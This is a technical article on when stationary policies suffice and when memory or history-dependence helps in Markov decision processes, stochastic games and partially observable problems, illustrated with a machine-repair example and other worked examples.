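# Stationary and history-dependent policies in repeated decision problems and games

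## Kinds of policy and what each costs

In a repeated decision problem, an agent takes a series of actions, each of which brings a payoff now and affects the situation the agent faces next. Examples include maintaining a machine and bargaining every year with the same supplier. A policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", is a complete rule for choosing these actions. A stationary policy uses only the present situation and applies the same rule whenever that situation recurs, while a general policy may use everything that has happened so far.

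Researchers in operations research, game theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that improve by trial and error) often consider only stationary policies because they are small and easy to handle. The loss from this restriction ranges from nothing to a great deal, depending largely on how many agents there are and what they can see.

### States, payoffs and other agents

The state is a description of the present situation, and payoffs and the probabilities of the next state depend on it. The history is the record of all states, actions and payoffs an agent has observed so far, including the current state. Later payoffs usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a payoff's value by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. Some problems instead use the long-run average payoff,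 which is the mean payoff per step as the number of steps grows without limit.

A Markov decision process is a repeated decision problem with one agent who observes the state. It consists of the states, the actions, the payoff for each action in each state, the probability of each next state, the discount factor and the starting point. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not help predict what comes next.

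Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of an agent in a three-cell corridor. The agent tries to step left or right, succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays put. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose the agent always tries to step right. From the middle cell, it gets the reward with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2, so the cell's value V satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V. This gives V ≈ 0.976, and the same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell.

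A stochastic game, or Markov game, has several agents, whose joint actions determine the payoffs and the chances of the next state. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the game alternates between two states whatever its two agents do, and one agent's gain is always the other's loss. In state 0 they play matching pennies. Each shows one side of a coin, and the first agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In state 1, the first agent's first action earns it 0 if the opponent plays its own first action and 3 if the opponent plays its second. The first agent's second action earns it 2 and −1 in the same two cases. If, in both states, the first agent plays its first action with probability 0.8 and the opponent plays its own first action with probability 0.25, the first agent's expected discounted total from state 0 is 6.71.

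### Three classes of policy

A stationary policy has one rule for each state. "Step right in every cell" is a stationary policy for the corridor. A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the step number, as in "step right for the first five decisions, then left". (Many papers call this a Markov or nonstationary Markov policy.) "Step right unless the last two attempts failed" also depends on earlier outcomes, so it belongs only to the class of general policies.

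Each kind of policy can be deterministic, where the rule specifies one action, or randomised, where the rule gives a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. A stationary policy can therefore produce unpredictable actions. For example, an agent that chooses its action by tossing a coin at every step follows a stationary policy, because the odds never change.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) sets out how the classes nest. Every stationary policy is a time-dependent policy that uses the same rule at every step, and every time-dependent policy is a general policy. Likewise, a deterministic rule is a randomised rule that puts probability 1 on a single action. But neither the deterministic time-dependent class nor the randomised stationary class contains the other. The first excludes a policy that chooses actions by coin toss in every state, and the second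 excludes one that switches actions deterministically after five steps.

### Counting the rules

Suppose a problem has n states and m actions, and a history records the states and the agent's own actions. Recording payoffs too would not increase the number of histories if the states and actions determine the payoffs. The first decision has n possible histories, one for each starting state. Each further decision adds an action and a new state, which multiplies the number by nm, so decision t has n(nm)ᵗ⁻¹ possible histories. With two states and two actions, the tenth decision has 2 × 4⁹ = 524,288 possible histories.

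| Class | Rules for T decisions | Rules for 2 states, 2 actions, 10 decisions | Deterministic policies in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | n | 2 | 4 |
| Time-dependent | nT | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| General | n((nm)ᵀ − 1)/(nm − 1) | 699,050 | 2 to the power 699,050 |

The last entry in the table has more than 210,000 digits. Randomised policies need the same number of rules, but each rule consists of m − 1 probabilities. Some histories may be impossible in a particular problem, so the figures for general policies are upper limits.

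The number of possible histories grows faster when there are other agents, because their actions enter the history too. If two agents have two actions each and both observe everything, each further decision multiplies the number of histories by eight instead of four, and there are more than 268 million at the tenth decision. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) lists the number of deterministic policies available to one agent in several standard test games. Over four steps, the agent has 2 to the power 585 policies in one game and 5 to the power 27,931 in another, even though this count leaves out the first state and considers only the agent's own actions.

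### Four different costs

These figures measure the size of a table, which is the memory needed to store a policy. Executing a policy, finding a good one, and learning or checking it from experience each have separate resource requirements, though discussions of policy classes often conflate them all.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) puts the storage required at the order of n for a stationary policy and nT for a time-dependent one. A full table for a general policy grows exponentially with T.

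Executing a policy takes much less memory than the size of its table suggests, because the record of one history grows in proportion to its length while the number of possible histories grows exponentially. At the tenth decision, an agent with a general policy needs only 19 bits to record which of 524,288 histories has occurred. A time-dependent policy needs a four-bit step counter, and a stationary policy needs no record. In the games that *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (2012) analyses, the working memory is at most of order T log n for any policy and log T for one that only counts steps.

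Finding a good policy in a larger class can be harder or easier than finding one in a smaller class. For one agent who sees the state and discounts the future, some stationary policy does as well as any general one, and the standard algorithms find it in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent cannot see the state, the search is much harder. Deciding whether a good enough stationary or time-dependent policy exists is then NP-complete, according to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), so no polynomial-time method is known or expected. For general policies the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes constrained problems in which finding even a nearly best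 stationary policy is NP-hard, a difficulty that general policies avoid.

With several agents, how well a policy does depends on what the others do, so "good" needs a definition. In the two-state game above, the first agent earned 6.71 against one particular opponent. A best response is a policy that does at least as well for the opponent as any other against the first agent's policy. If the opponent switches to one, the same calculation gives the first agent −1.26.

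A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that the agents execute independently, where each policy is a best response to the others. In this game's equilibrium, the first agent plays each of its two actions with equal probability in both states, which guarantees it 4.74 from state 0 whatever the opponent does.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint plan, possibly coordinated by shared randomness such as a public coin toss, in which no agent gains by committing to a different policy before it learns which actions the coin toss selects for it. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which each agent randomises separately.

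A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known or expected. This differs from the NP-hardness of deciding whether a good enough policy exists, because a one-shot game with finitely many agents and actions always has a Nash equilibrium, and the only difficulty is finding one.

Policies also differ in how much experience they require when an agent, or its designer, does not know the payoffs and probabilities and must estimate them. The usual measure is sample complexity, which Liotet defines as the number of samples the agent collects by interacting with its environment. A full table needs many samples. A thousand trial runs of ten decisions test at most a thousand of its 524,288 rules for the tenth decision. The same runs would use a stationary policy's two rules ten thousand times in total,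 though one state may turn up far more often than the other.

### A summary in place of a table

An agent can follow a general policy by keeping a summary of the past, called the memory state, and updating it after each step, rather than listing an action for every history. A policy with finite memory consists of a starting memory state, a rule that picks an action from the current state and memory state, and a rule that updates the memory.

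*Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) gives an example in which one bit of memory is enough. From a central position, an agent can go to either of two places, and it then returns to the centre. Its goal is to visit both places infinitely often. A deterministic stationary policy fails because it always sends the agent the same way. One bit that records the last place visited lets the agent alternate. An agent with no memory can also succeed with probability 1 by tossing a coin each time it is at the centre.

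A policy with finite memory is a stationary policy on an enlarged state, the pair made up of the original state s and the memory state q. Whenever the same pair recurs, the same rule applies. This makes such policies easy to evaluate if the probabilities are known. For a deterministic policy that picks action a at the pair (s, q) and then updates the memory to q′, the value V satisfies

V(s, q) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, q′),

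where r is the payoff, p the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. There is one linear equation for each pair. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) uses a system of the same kind for problems in which the agent cannot see the state.

A policy with one memory state is stationary. In the problem with two states and two actions, a policy with one bit of memory needs four rules for acting and eight entries for updating the memory, compared with 699,050 rules in the full table. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that a step counter is also a form of memory. A policy with ten memory states that advance by one at each decision has the same 20 rules for acting as the time-dependent policy. Garrido-Merchán shows that if the opponents in a stochastic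 game use fixed policies with finite memory, the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process whose state also includes the opponents' memory states. If the agent cannot observe those memory states, its problem is partially observable.

A general policy can be stored compactly even when no small set of memory states is enough. In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) study games in which a coordinator recommends actions to the agents. For each state, their method stores the set of payoff combinations that some policy can achieve from that state, and it represents a policy by the payoffs it induces. During play, a computer works out the rule for the history that has actually occurred. This makes storage manageable, but it requires computing the sets beforehand and doing more computation at each step. Memory can also make planning easier. In one family of problems, Bovy and colleagues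 find that allowing more memory states moves the search for a policy into a complexity class that is no harder and probably easier.

Even the number of memory states can be a misleading measure of a policy's complexity. In one of Randour's examples, an agent must repeat an action N times before doing something else. This takes N + 1 memory states, but an engineer would implement it with a counter. A stationary policy has only one memory state, but for a large grid it may fill an enormous table, or it may reduce to a few tests such as "if the target is to the left, go left".

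### The practical case for stationary policies

In *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, Vrieze notes that implementing a general policy is "often a huge task" because each choice may depend on the entire history, whereas a stationary policy requires the agent to remember only one rule per state. A stationary policy that is within a small margin of optimal also stays within that margin in a version of the game where the players see only the current state. Vrieze adds that stationary policies are easier to analyse because their discounted total payoffs have a closed form, (I − γP)⁻¹r, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the chosen policies, r is the vector of expected payoffs, and I is the identity matrix.

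The argument from implementation is weaker than it looks, because it compares stationary policies with ones that need the whole history, while many useful policies need to remember only a bit or a counter. The closed form also applies to finite-memory policies once the state is enlarged to include the memory. The argument from information is stronger, because even one bit of memory is useless if the agent cannot observe the event it should record, and a stationary policy never depends on such an observation. Vrieze does not treat these arguments as decisive, and notes in the same chapter that under the long-run average payoff, players generally need history-dependent policies to play nearly optimally or in equilibrium.

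## A machine to be repaired: one agent who sees the state

A factory owner has a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 per step and has a 0.5 chance of wearing out by the next step. A worn machine earns 4 if the owner runs it, and it stays worn. If the owner repairs it, it earns nothing in that step and is good in the next. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The owner always sees the machine's condition and knows all these numbers, but later cases drop both assumptions.

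A stationary policy for this problem needs a rule only for a worn machine, because the owner has no decision to make when the machine is good. A general policy could also use the machine's age, the number of past repairs or how long the last repair lasted, but using this information cannot raise the owner's expected discounted total above that of the best stationary policy. The proof has three steps, and the result has exceptions where one of them fails.

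### The Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted total that any policy can earn from state s. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

As before, r is the payoff and p the transition probability. For the machine, this gives two equations:

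V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 V(good) + 0.5 V(worn))

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 V(worn) and 0.9 V(good).

Suppose repairing a worn machine is the better choice. Then V(worn) = 0.9 V(good), and substituting this into the first equation gives V(good) = 10/0.145 ≈ 68.97 and V(worn) ≈ 62.07. Running a worn machine once and repairing it afterwards earns 4 + 0.9 × 62.07 ≈ 59.86, which is less than 62.07, so repairing immediately is better. If the owner instead never repairs, a worn machine is worth 40 and a good one about 50.91, so a single repair would raise the worn machine's value to 0.9 × 50.91 ≈ 45.82. With these payoffs, repairing is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.5.

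No other pair of values solves the equations. When two different guesses are put into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most 0.9 times as much as the guesses did, so two solutions would have to coincide. For the same reason, an owner can start from any guess and apply the equations repeatedly to approach the true values. If the owner starts from zero, the values after 50 rounds are within 0.36 of the true ones.

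The equation also bounds what general policies can earn. After any history and for any action, the payoff now plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state is at most the value of the present state. Adding up these inequalities over all steps shows that no policy earns more than 68.97 from a good machine. But this bound applies only when the owner maximises a single expected total. The longer argument below describes everything a general policy can achieve on average, so it also covers problems with constraints or several objectives.

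### From the whole history to a clock

An owner could toss a fair coin the first time the machine is worn, then repair it that time and every later time it is worn if the coin lands heads, and never repair it if the coin lands tails. This is a general policy, because what the owner does with a worn machine can depend on an earlier coin toss.

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, show how to replace any such policy with a randomised time-dependent one. For each decision t and each state s, work out how likely the original policy is to take action a, given that the process is in state s at that point:

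π′ₜ(a | s) = P(aₜ = a | sₜ = s, starting state).

The new policy uses these probabilities and ignores the rest of the history. For the coin-tossing owner and a machine that starts out good, the first few are:

| Decision | Chance that the machine is worn | Chance that it is worn and the owner repairs it | New policy's repair probability when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
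| 4 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.15625 | 0.25 |

We can prove by induction that the two policies give every pair of state and action the same probability at every decision. They start in the same state. Suppose the claim holds at decision t. The chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so both policies give the same probabilities for the state at decision t + 1. By construction, they choose each action with the same probability in each of those states, so the claim holds at decision t + 1 as well.

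The induction relies on the Markov assumption and a fixed starting point. In the lecture notes *Markovian Policy*, Mansour (1999) states the theorem as one replacement policy for each initial state, and a different initial state may require a different policy.

The two policies give the same probabilities at each step, but the probabilities of sequences across steps can differ. The coin-tossing owner never runs a worn machine at decision 2 and then repairs it at decision 3. Under the replacement policy, this sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The difference doesn't affect an expected total, but it matters for objectives that depend on the whole sequence of states and actions.

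### From a clock to a stationary policy

The second step uses the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the owner always repairs, starting from a good machine, the shares are 0.690 for a good machine and 0.310 for repairing a worn one. If the owner never repairs, they are 0.182 for a good machine and 0.818 for running a worn one. The coin-tossing owner's shares are the averages of these: 0.436 good, 0.155 worn and repaired, and 0.409 worn and run.

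For discounted problems with a fixed starting distribution, every policy has a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, as Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, note. To find it, divide the share of each action in a state by the total share of that state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

For the coin-tossing owner, this gives a stationary policy that repairs a worn machine with probability 0.155/0.564 = 0.275 at every decision. Both policies earn 59.94, although their repair probabilities differ at individual steps. At decision 2, for example, the coin-tossing owner repairs a worn machine with probability 0.5.

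The division works because of a balance condition that every policy satisfies. The share of time in a state equals the contribution of the starting point plus γ times the flow into that state:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where μ gives the starting probabilities and the last sum runs over all states and actions. Once the action probabilities in each state are fixed, these equations have exactly one solution for the shares of the states. The original policy's shares satisfy them with the new stationary policy's action probabilities, and so do the stationary policy's own shares. The two sets of shares must therefore be equal.

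### Why the best policy need not randomise

Third, the expected discounted total is linear in the occupancy measure. It equals Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) / (1 − γ), which weights each share by its payoff. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) write the same formula with costs instead of payoffs and note that it turns the search for a best policy into a linear program. A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, which here are the balance condition and the requirement that no share is negative.

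With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a region with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy. A linear function on this region reaches its maximum at some corner, so some deterministic stationary policy is optimal among all policies.

The machine has only two such policies, and everything else lies on a straight line between them. If the machine starts out good, the balance condition gives

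expected total = 50.91 + 58.18 × discounted share of repairs

for every policy, however complicated. Never repairing gives a share of zero, and always repairing gives the largest possible share, 0.310, and a total of 68.97. Any other policy does no better than a mixture of the two.

### A cap on repairs

Now suppose the repair crew has other work, and the expected discounted share of repairs must not exceed 0.2. Always repairing breaks this cap, so the best deterministic stationary policy is never to repair, which is worth 50.91. By the formula, a policy that uses the full allowance is worth 50.91 + 58.18 × 0.2 ≈ 62.55.

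A randomised stationary policy achieves this. By the balance condition, the machine is good for a share 0.509 of the time and worn for 0.491, so repairing a worn machine with probability 0.2/0.491 ≈ 0.407 uses exactly the allowed share of 0.2. The cap removes the corner at which the owner always repairs, and the new corner lies partway along the line between the two deterministic policies.

The owner could also meet the cap by randomising only once, at the start, choosing with probability 0.644 always to repair and otherwise never to repair. This earns 62.55, the same as randomising at every step. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved that any rule with an initial draw can be replaced by one without it that gives the process the same probabilities. Here that rule is to repair with probability 0.644 the first time the machine is worn and to repeat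 that choice whenever it is worn again.

Letting the policy depend on time can also replace most of the randomness. An owner who repairs a worn machine up to and including decision 10, and never afterwards, earns 62.20 without randomising. Allowing one more repair at decision 28 raises this to 62.54. So the case for randomising under a constraint is strongest when the owner wants to keep the policy stationary.

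Finer information about the state can serve the same purpose. Suppose that the owner measures wear on a continuous scale, and every exact reading has probability zero, both at the start and after any action. Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that a deterministic stationary policy can then match the expected totals of any policy, even for several payoffs at once. Roughly, the owner can use small differences between readings, instead of a coin toss, to decide which machines to repair.

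The cap above applies to the expected share of repairs from the start. The randomised policy breaks it once the machine is worn, when the expected share from then on is 0.244. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* studies constraints that must hold again after every history that can occur. In its example, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability and moves to a third, where the agent can choose a safe action or one that earns 1 and costs 1. The constraints allow no expected later cost if the process started in the first state, but allow a cost of 1 if it started in the second.

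A stationary policy must always choose the safe action, and earns nothing. Letting it count steps does not help, because both starting states lead to the third state at the same step. A general policy that remembers the starting state takes the profitable action only when it is allowed, and earns γ/2, or 0.45 if γ = 0.9. The matching argument fails because it preserves averages over all the histories that lead to a state, while these constraints apply to each history separately.

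### Several objectives

An owner might also treat profit and the use of the repair crew as two objectives, without fixing a cap in advance. There is then no single best policy, but a set of efficient combinations in which neither objective can improve unless the other gets worse. For the machine, these combinations form a straight line from no repairs with a profit of 50.91 to a repair share of 0.310 with a profit of 68.97. Deterministic stationary policies reach only the two ends of the line, while randomised stationary policies reach every point between them.

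*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) develops a Bellman equation for such problems. A policy's value function gives its vector of expected costs from each starting state, and the equation describes the set of value functions that randomised time-dependent policies can produce. Combining any action probabilities for the present step with any value function in the set for the later steps, as in the ordinary Bellman equation, gives another value function in the set. Every value function in the set can be built this way.

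Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one has more than one solution. The empty set satisfies it trivially. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the set they want is the largest bounded solution.

They also show that memory can be useful when there is more than one objective. In one of their examples, the agent cannot influence how the process moves between two states, A and B, but it chooses at each step which of two costs to incur. With γ = 0.9, it can obtain the costs (10, 0) from A by always choosing the first, and (0, 10) from B by always choosing the second. No single time-dependent policy produces both results, because after the first step it does not distinguish between the two starting states. A general policy can produce both, because its choices can depend on the starting state. With a single objective, this memory is unnecessary, since the policy that solves the Bellman equation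 is optimal from every start.

### Deadlines and long-run averages

The argument for stationary policies assumes that the future looks the same whenever a state recurs. This is not true if the owner will close the factory after a fixed number of decisions. At the last decision a repair is useless, so the owner should run a worn machine for 4. With two decisions left, repairing it earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, while running it twice earns 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. The best policy is therefore to repair a worn machine except at the last decision.

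With three decisions in total and a good machine at the start, this policy earns 21.39. The best stationary policy, even if randomising is allowed, is never to repair, and it earns 20.76. The first step of the proof still holds, so time-dependent policies can do as well as history-dependent ones, and the owner needs to know only the machine's current state and how many decisions are left.

Stationary policies are still enough for the long-run average in a finite problem without constraints. Always repairing keeps the machine good two-thirds of the time and earns 6.67 per step on average, while never repairing earns 4. Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, shows that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal if changing a finite stretch at the start of a run never changes its score and interleaving two runs never scores higher than the better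 of the two. The result covers the long-run average and several other ways of scoring an infinite run.

Randour's earlier example, in which an agent must keep visiting two places, lacks the second property. A run that keeps returning to only one of the places fails, but interleaving two such runs, one for each place, succeeds.

Constraints on long-run averages can make even randomised stationary policies inadequate. This happens in multichain problems, where some policy can lead to two or more separate groups of states, each of which the process never leaves once it enters. Suppose a worn machine is beyond repair. Its owner can earn 4 per step by running it or 6 per step by leasing it out permanently, but the expected long-run share of time on lease must not exceed one half. A stationary policy that leases with positive probability at each step is certain to lease the machine eventually,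 so the long-run share is 1. The only stationary policy that meets the constraint is never to lease, which earns 4 per step.

A time-dependent policy does better, averaging 5, by leasing with probability 0.5 at the first decision and never afterwards. Derman and Strauch wrote their note with such problems in mind. Earlier work had shown that the best rule under constraints on long-run shares may not be stationary, and they showed that a time-dependent rule is always enough. They also report that stationary policies are enough if every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single such group of states, as in the original machine problem.

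Discounting would remove the difficulty in the lease example. With γ = 0.9, an owner who leases with probability 1/11 at each step keeps the expected discounted share on lease at exactly one half. Under discounting, a later start reduces the lease's share, whereas the time before the lease does not affect the long-run average.

### When a single run has to go well

So far, the owner has cared about expected totals or expected shares. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) study an agent whose task is to explore its surroundings evenly. They measure evenness by the entropy of the visits, −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Entropy is highest when every state gets the same share.

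One way to apply this measure is to take the entropy of the expected visits. By the matching argument, memory is then useless except for counting steps, because a randomised time-dependent policy can reproduce the expected visits of any general policy. The other way is to calculate the entropy of the visits in each run and then take the expectation, which is the relevant objective for an agent that gets only one run. The matching argument does not apply here, because evenness within a run depends on which visits occur together in that run.

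Mutti and colleagues describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If it chooses a room at random each time it is in the middle, it visits the rooms equally often on average, but in some runs it explores the same room twice. An agent that remembers which room it has explored can always go to the other. If movements never fail, however, knowing the time would work just as well, since the agent could go left at the first decision and right when it is due back in the middle.

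With a small change to the example, a time-dependent policy is no longer enough. Suppose the agent starts in one of the rooms at random, passes through the middle, and chooses a room for its third and last visit. If it picks the room it has not seen, it visits each of the three places once and the entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it returns to the first room, the entropy is 0.92 bits. A time-dependent policy cannot use the starting room to make this choice, so it always averages 1.25 bits, while a general policy can get 1.58 bits every time. The entropy of the expected visits, however, is 1.58 bits both for an agent that remembers its first room and for one that tosses a coin.

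Mutti and colleagues prove that the single-run objective always has an optimal general policy that is deterministic. The best time-dependent policy is suboptimal whenever it has to randomise. It randomises because different histories require different actions and it cannot distinguish between them, whereas an agent that knows its history can take the right action.

Finding an optimal general policy is NP-hard, however. Solving the Bellman equation with each history as a state is practical only for short runs, because long runs have too many histories. Mutti and colleagues prove hardness by a chain of reductions through problems with hidden states. Santos and colleagues give a shorter proof for discounted problems whose objectives are not linear in the occupancy measure. It starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. The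 agent passes through one state for each number and either includes the number or leaves it out. The objective is the squared difference between the sum and the target, so a policy with a score of zero exists exactly when such a subset does.

In that construction each number comes up once, in a fixed order, so remembering earlier choices gives the agent no advantage over a deterministic stationary policy. The difficulty comes from the objective, and restricting the agent to such policies would not remove it.

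Santos and colleagues also show that in the discounted single-run problem, the best time-dependent policy can beat every stationary one, and the best general policy can beat every time-dependent one. The agent needs to keep only the discounted visits so far to each state-action pair, not its full history, although the number of possible records can still grow very quickly.

Their method plans during the run instead of working out a rule for every record in advance. At each step it simulates possible continuations from the current record and picks an action. On an exploration task in FrozenLake, a standard grid-world test, it scored 0.40 with 4,000 simulations per step, compared with 0.48 for the policy that is optimal for expected visits and 0.51 for random actions. Lower scores are better. When the task was to imitate a good policy in a simulated taxi, the method only matched the policy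 optimised for expected visits.

The amount of memory an agent needs depends on the problem. Mutti and colleagues found that in a three-state version of the two-room task, the agent needed to remember only its last two states. In RiverSwim, another three-state task, an agent that remembered less than the whole run still incurred some loss.

For other non-linear objectives, a single running total is enough. An owner with a loan to repay, for example, may care about the chance of earning too little as well as average earnings. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) covers a class of objectives that depend on the whole distribution of the total. Under its conditions, some policy that uses only the step number, the state and a running total does at least as well as any given general policy. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement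 Learning* (2024) extends the matching argument to a model of choice in which people weigh gains, losses and small probabilities unevenly. The construction is Derman and Strauch's, with the payoff so far added to the state.

### Best responses in games

The result for one agent carries over to part of a stochastic game. Suppose that every agent except one uses a fixed stationary policy, and the remaining agent sees the state. When it takes action a in state s, the others choose their joint action b with some probability π(b | s), which depends only on s. Averaging over their actions gives

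r̄(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) r(s, a, b) and p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b).

These are the payoffs and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. The remaining agent therefore has a deterministic stationary best response, and no general policy does better against these opponents.

In the two-state game from the first section, for example, the opponent plays its first action with probability 0.25 in both states, and the first agent earned 6.71 with a randomised policy. In matching pennies, the first agent earns 0.5 on average by playing its second action and loses 0.5 by playing its first. In the other state, it earns 2.25 on average by playing its first action and loses 0.25 by playing its second. Its best response is therefore to play the second action in matching pennies and the first action in the other state. Since the game alternates between the states, this policy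 earns (0.5 + 0.9 × 2.25)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 13.29.

This also simplifies the test for a Nash equilibrium. A set of stationary policies is an equilibrium if no agent gains by switching to one of its own deterministic stationary policies, even when general policies are allowed. The test amounts to solving one Bellman equation per agent.

The corollary requires the other agents' policies to stay fixed. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) studies a principal who wants to influence a second agent that responds to the principal's policy. Several routes may lead to the same state, and the principal may prefer one of them. With a general policy, the principal can treat the agent differently depending on the route it took, which gives the agent a reason to take the preferred one. A time-dependent policy cannot provide this incentive, because it does not distinguish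 between the routes, and in some problems it earns the principal strictly less. Approximating the best time-dependent policy within a certain constant factor is NP-hard, while a polynomial-time algorithm finds a nearly optimal general policy.

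## Two states that look alike: one agent who cannot see the state

The factory owner in the last section always knew whether the machine was good or worn. Often an agent has only indirect evidence of the state. A doctor sees symptoms, and a robot with short-range sensors detects the nearest walls. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by giving the agent an observation o with probability p(o | s) in each state s. The agent's history contains its observations and actions, but not the states.

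An agent who cannot see the state cannot follow a policy with one rule per state. It can still follow a memoryless policy, which applies the same rule whenever an observation recurs. If every state has its own observation, this is an ordinary stationary policy, and the best one is optimal among all policies. If some states look alike, the best memoryless policy can earn much less reward than a policy that uses a little memory.

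### One observation for two states

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that produce the same observation. With payoffs of 1 and −1, it works as follows:

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 1 |

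The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent who saw the state would earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10.

The only deterministic memoryless policies are always playing A and always playing B. If the agent always plays A, its first payoff is 0 on average. From then on it is in state 2 and loses 1 at every step, so its expected total is −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9. Always playing B gives the same total.

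Now suppose the agent plays A with probability p at every step. The first payoff still averages 0. After that, the state depends only on the previous action, so the agent earns 1 if it switches actions and loses 1 if it repeats one. Two consecutive actions are independent, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p) and match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The expected payoff is therefore −(2p − 1)² at each later step and −9(2p − 1)² in total. The total is highest when p = 1/2, where it equals 0.

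An agent that alternates between A and B, beginning with A, earns 10 if it starts in state 1. If it starts in state 2, it loses 1 at the first step and then earns 1 at every later step, for a total of 8. The average is 9. No policy does better, because the first payoff averages 0 whatever the agent does and no later payoff exceeds 1. The agent needs only one bit of memory, to record either its last action or whether the step number is odd or even.

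Multiplying every payoff by R also multiplies these differences by R. Singh and colleagues use this to show that failing to distinguish just two states can reduce an agent's payoff by an arbitrarily large amount.

The sufficiency proof for visible states fails here at its second step. Converting the alternating policy's occupancy measure into a stationary policy gives the rule "play A in state 1, and in state 2 play B with probability 0.905". This policy is also worth 9, but the agent cannot follow it because it cannot tell the two states apart.

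### The machine behind a closed door

Memory makes a smaller difference in the machine problem. Suppose the owner can no longer see the machine's condition, or the earnings from each step, which would reveal the condition. The owner can order a repair at any time, and repairing a good machine also earns nothing and leaves it good. The machine starts out good, and the other numbers are as before.

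The best deterministic memoryless policy is never to repair, since always repairing earns nothing. If the owner runs the machine with probability u at each step and otherwise repairs it, the expected total is (10u − 7.2u²)/(0.1 − 0.045u). The maximum is 53.42, at u ≈ 0.86, which means about one repair every seven steps.

An owner who counts the steps since the last repair can do better. At the first four decisions after a repair takes effect, the chance that the machine is worn is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so running it earns 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75 on average. Three runs followed by a repair, repeated forever, earn (10 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 5.5)/(1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 60.35, compared with 60.15 for a cycle with two runs and 59.14 for one with four. The three-run cycle has four steps, so two bits of memory are enough to follow it.

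| Best policy of each kind | Two look-alike states | Unseen machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | −9 | 50.91 |
| Randomised, memoryless | 0 | 53.42 |
| General | 9 | 60.35 |
| State visible | 10 | 68.97 |

In the first problem, memory closes nine-tenths of the gap in value between the best randomised memoryless policy and the best policy that sees the state, but in the second it closes less than half. The machine in the second problem wears out at random, and the owner cannot tell when this has happened from a record of their own actions.

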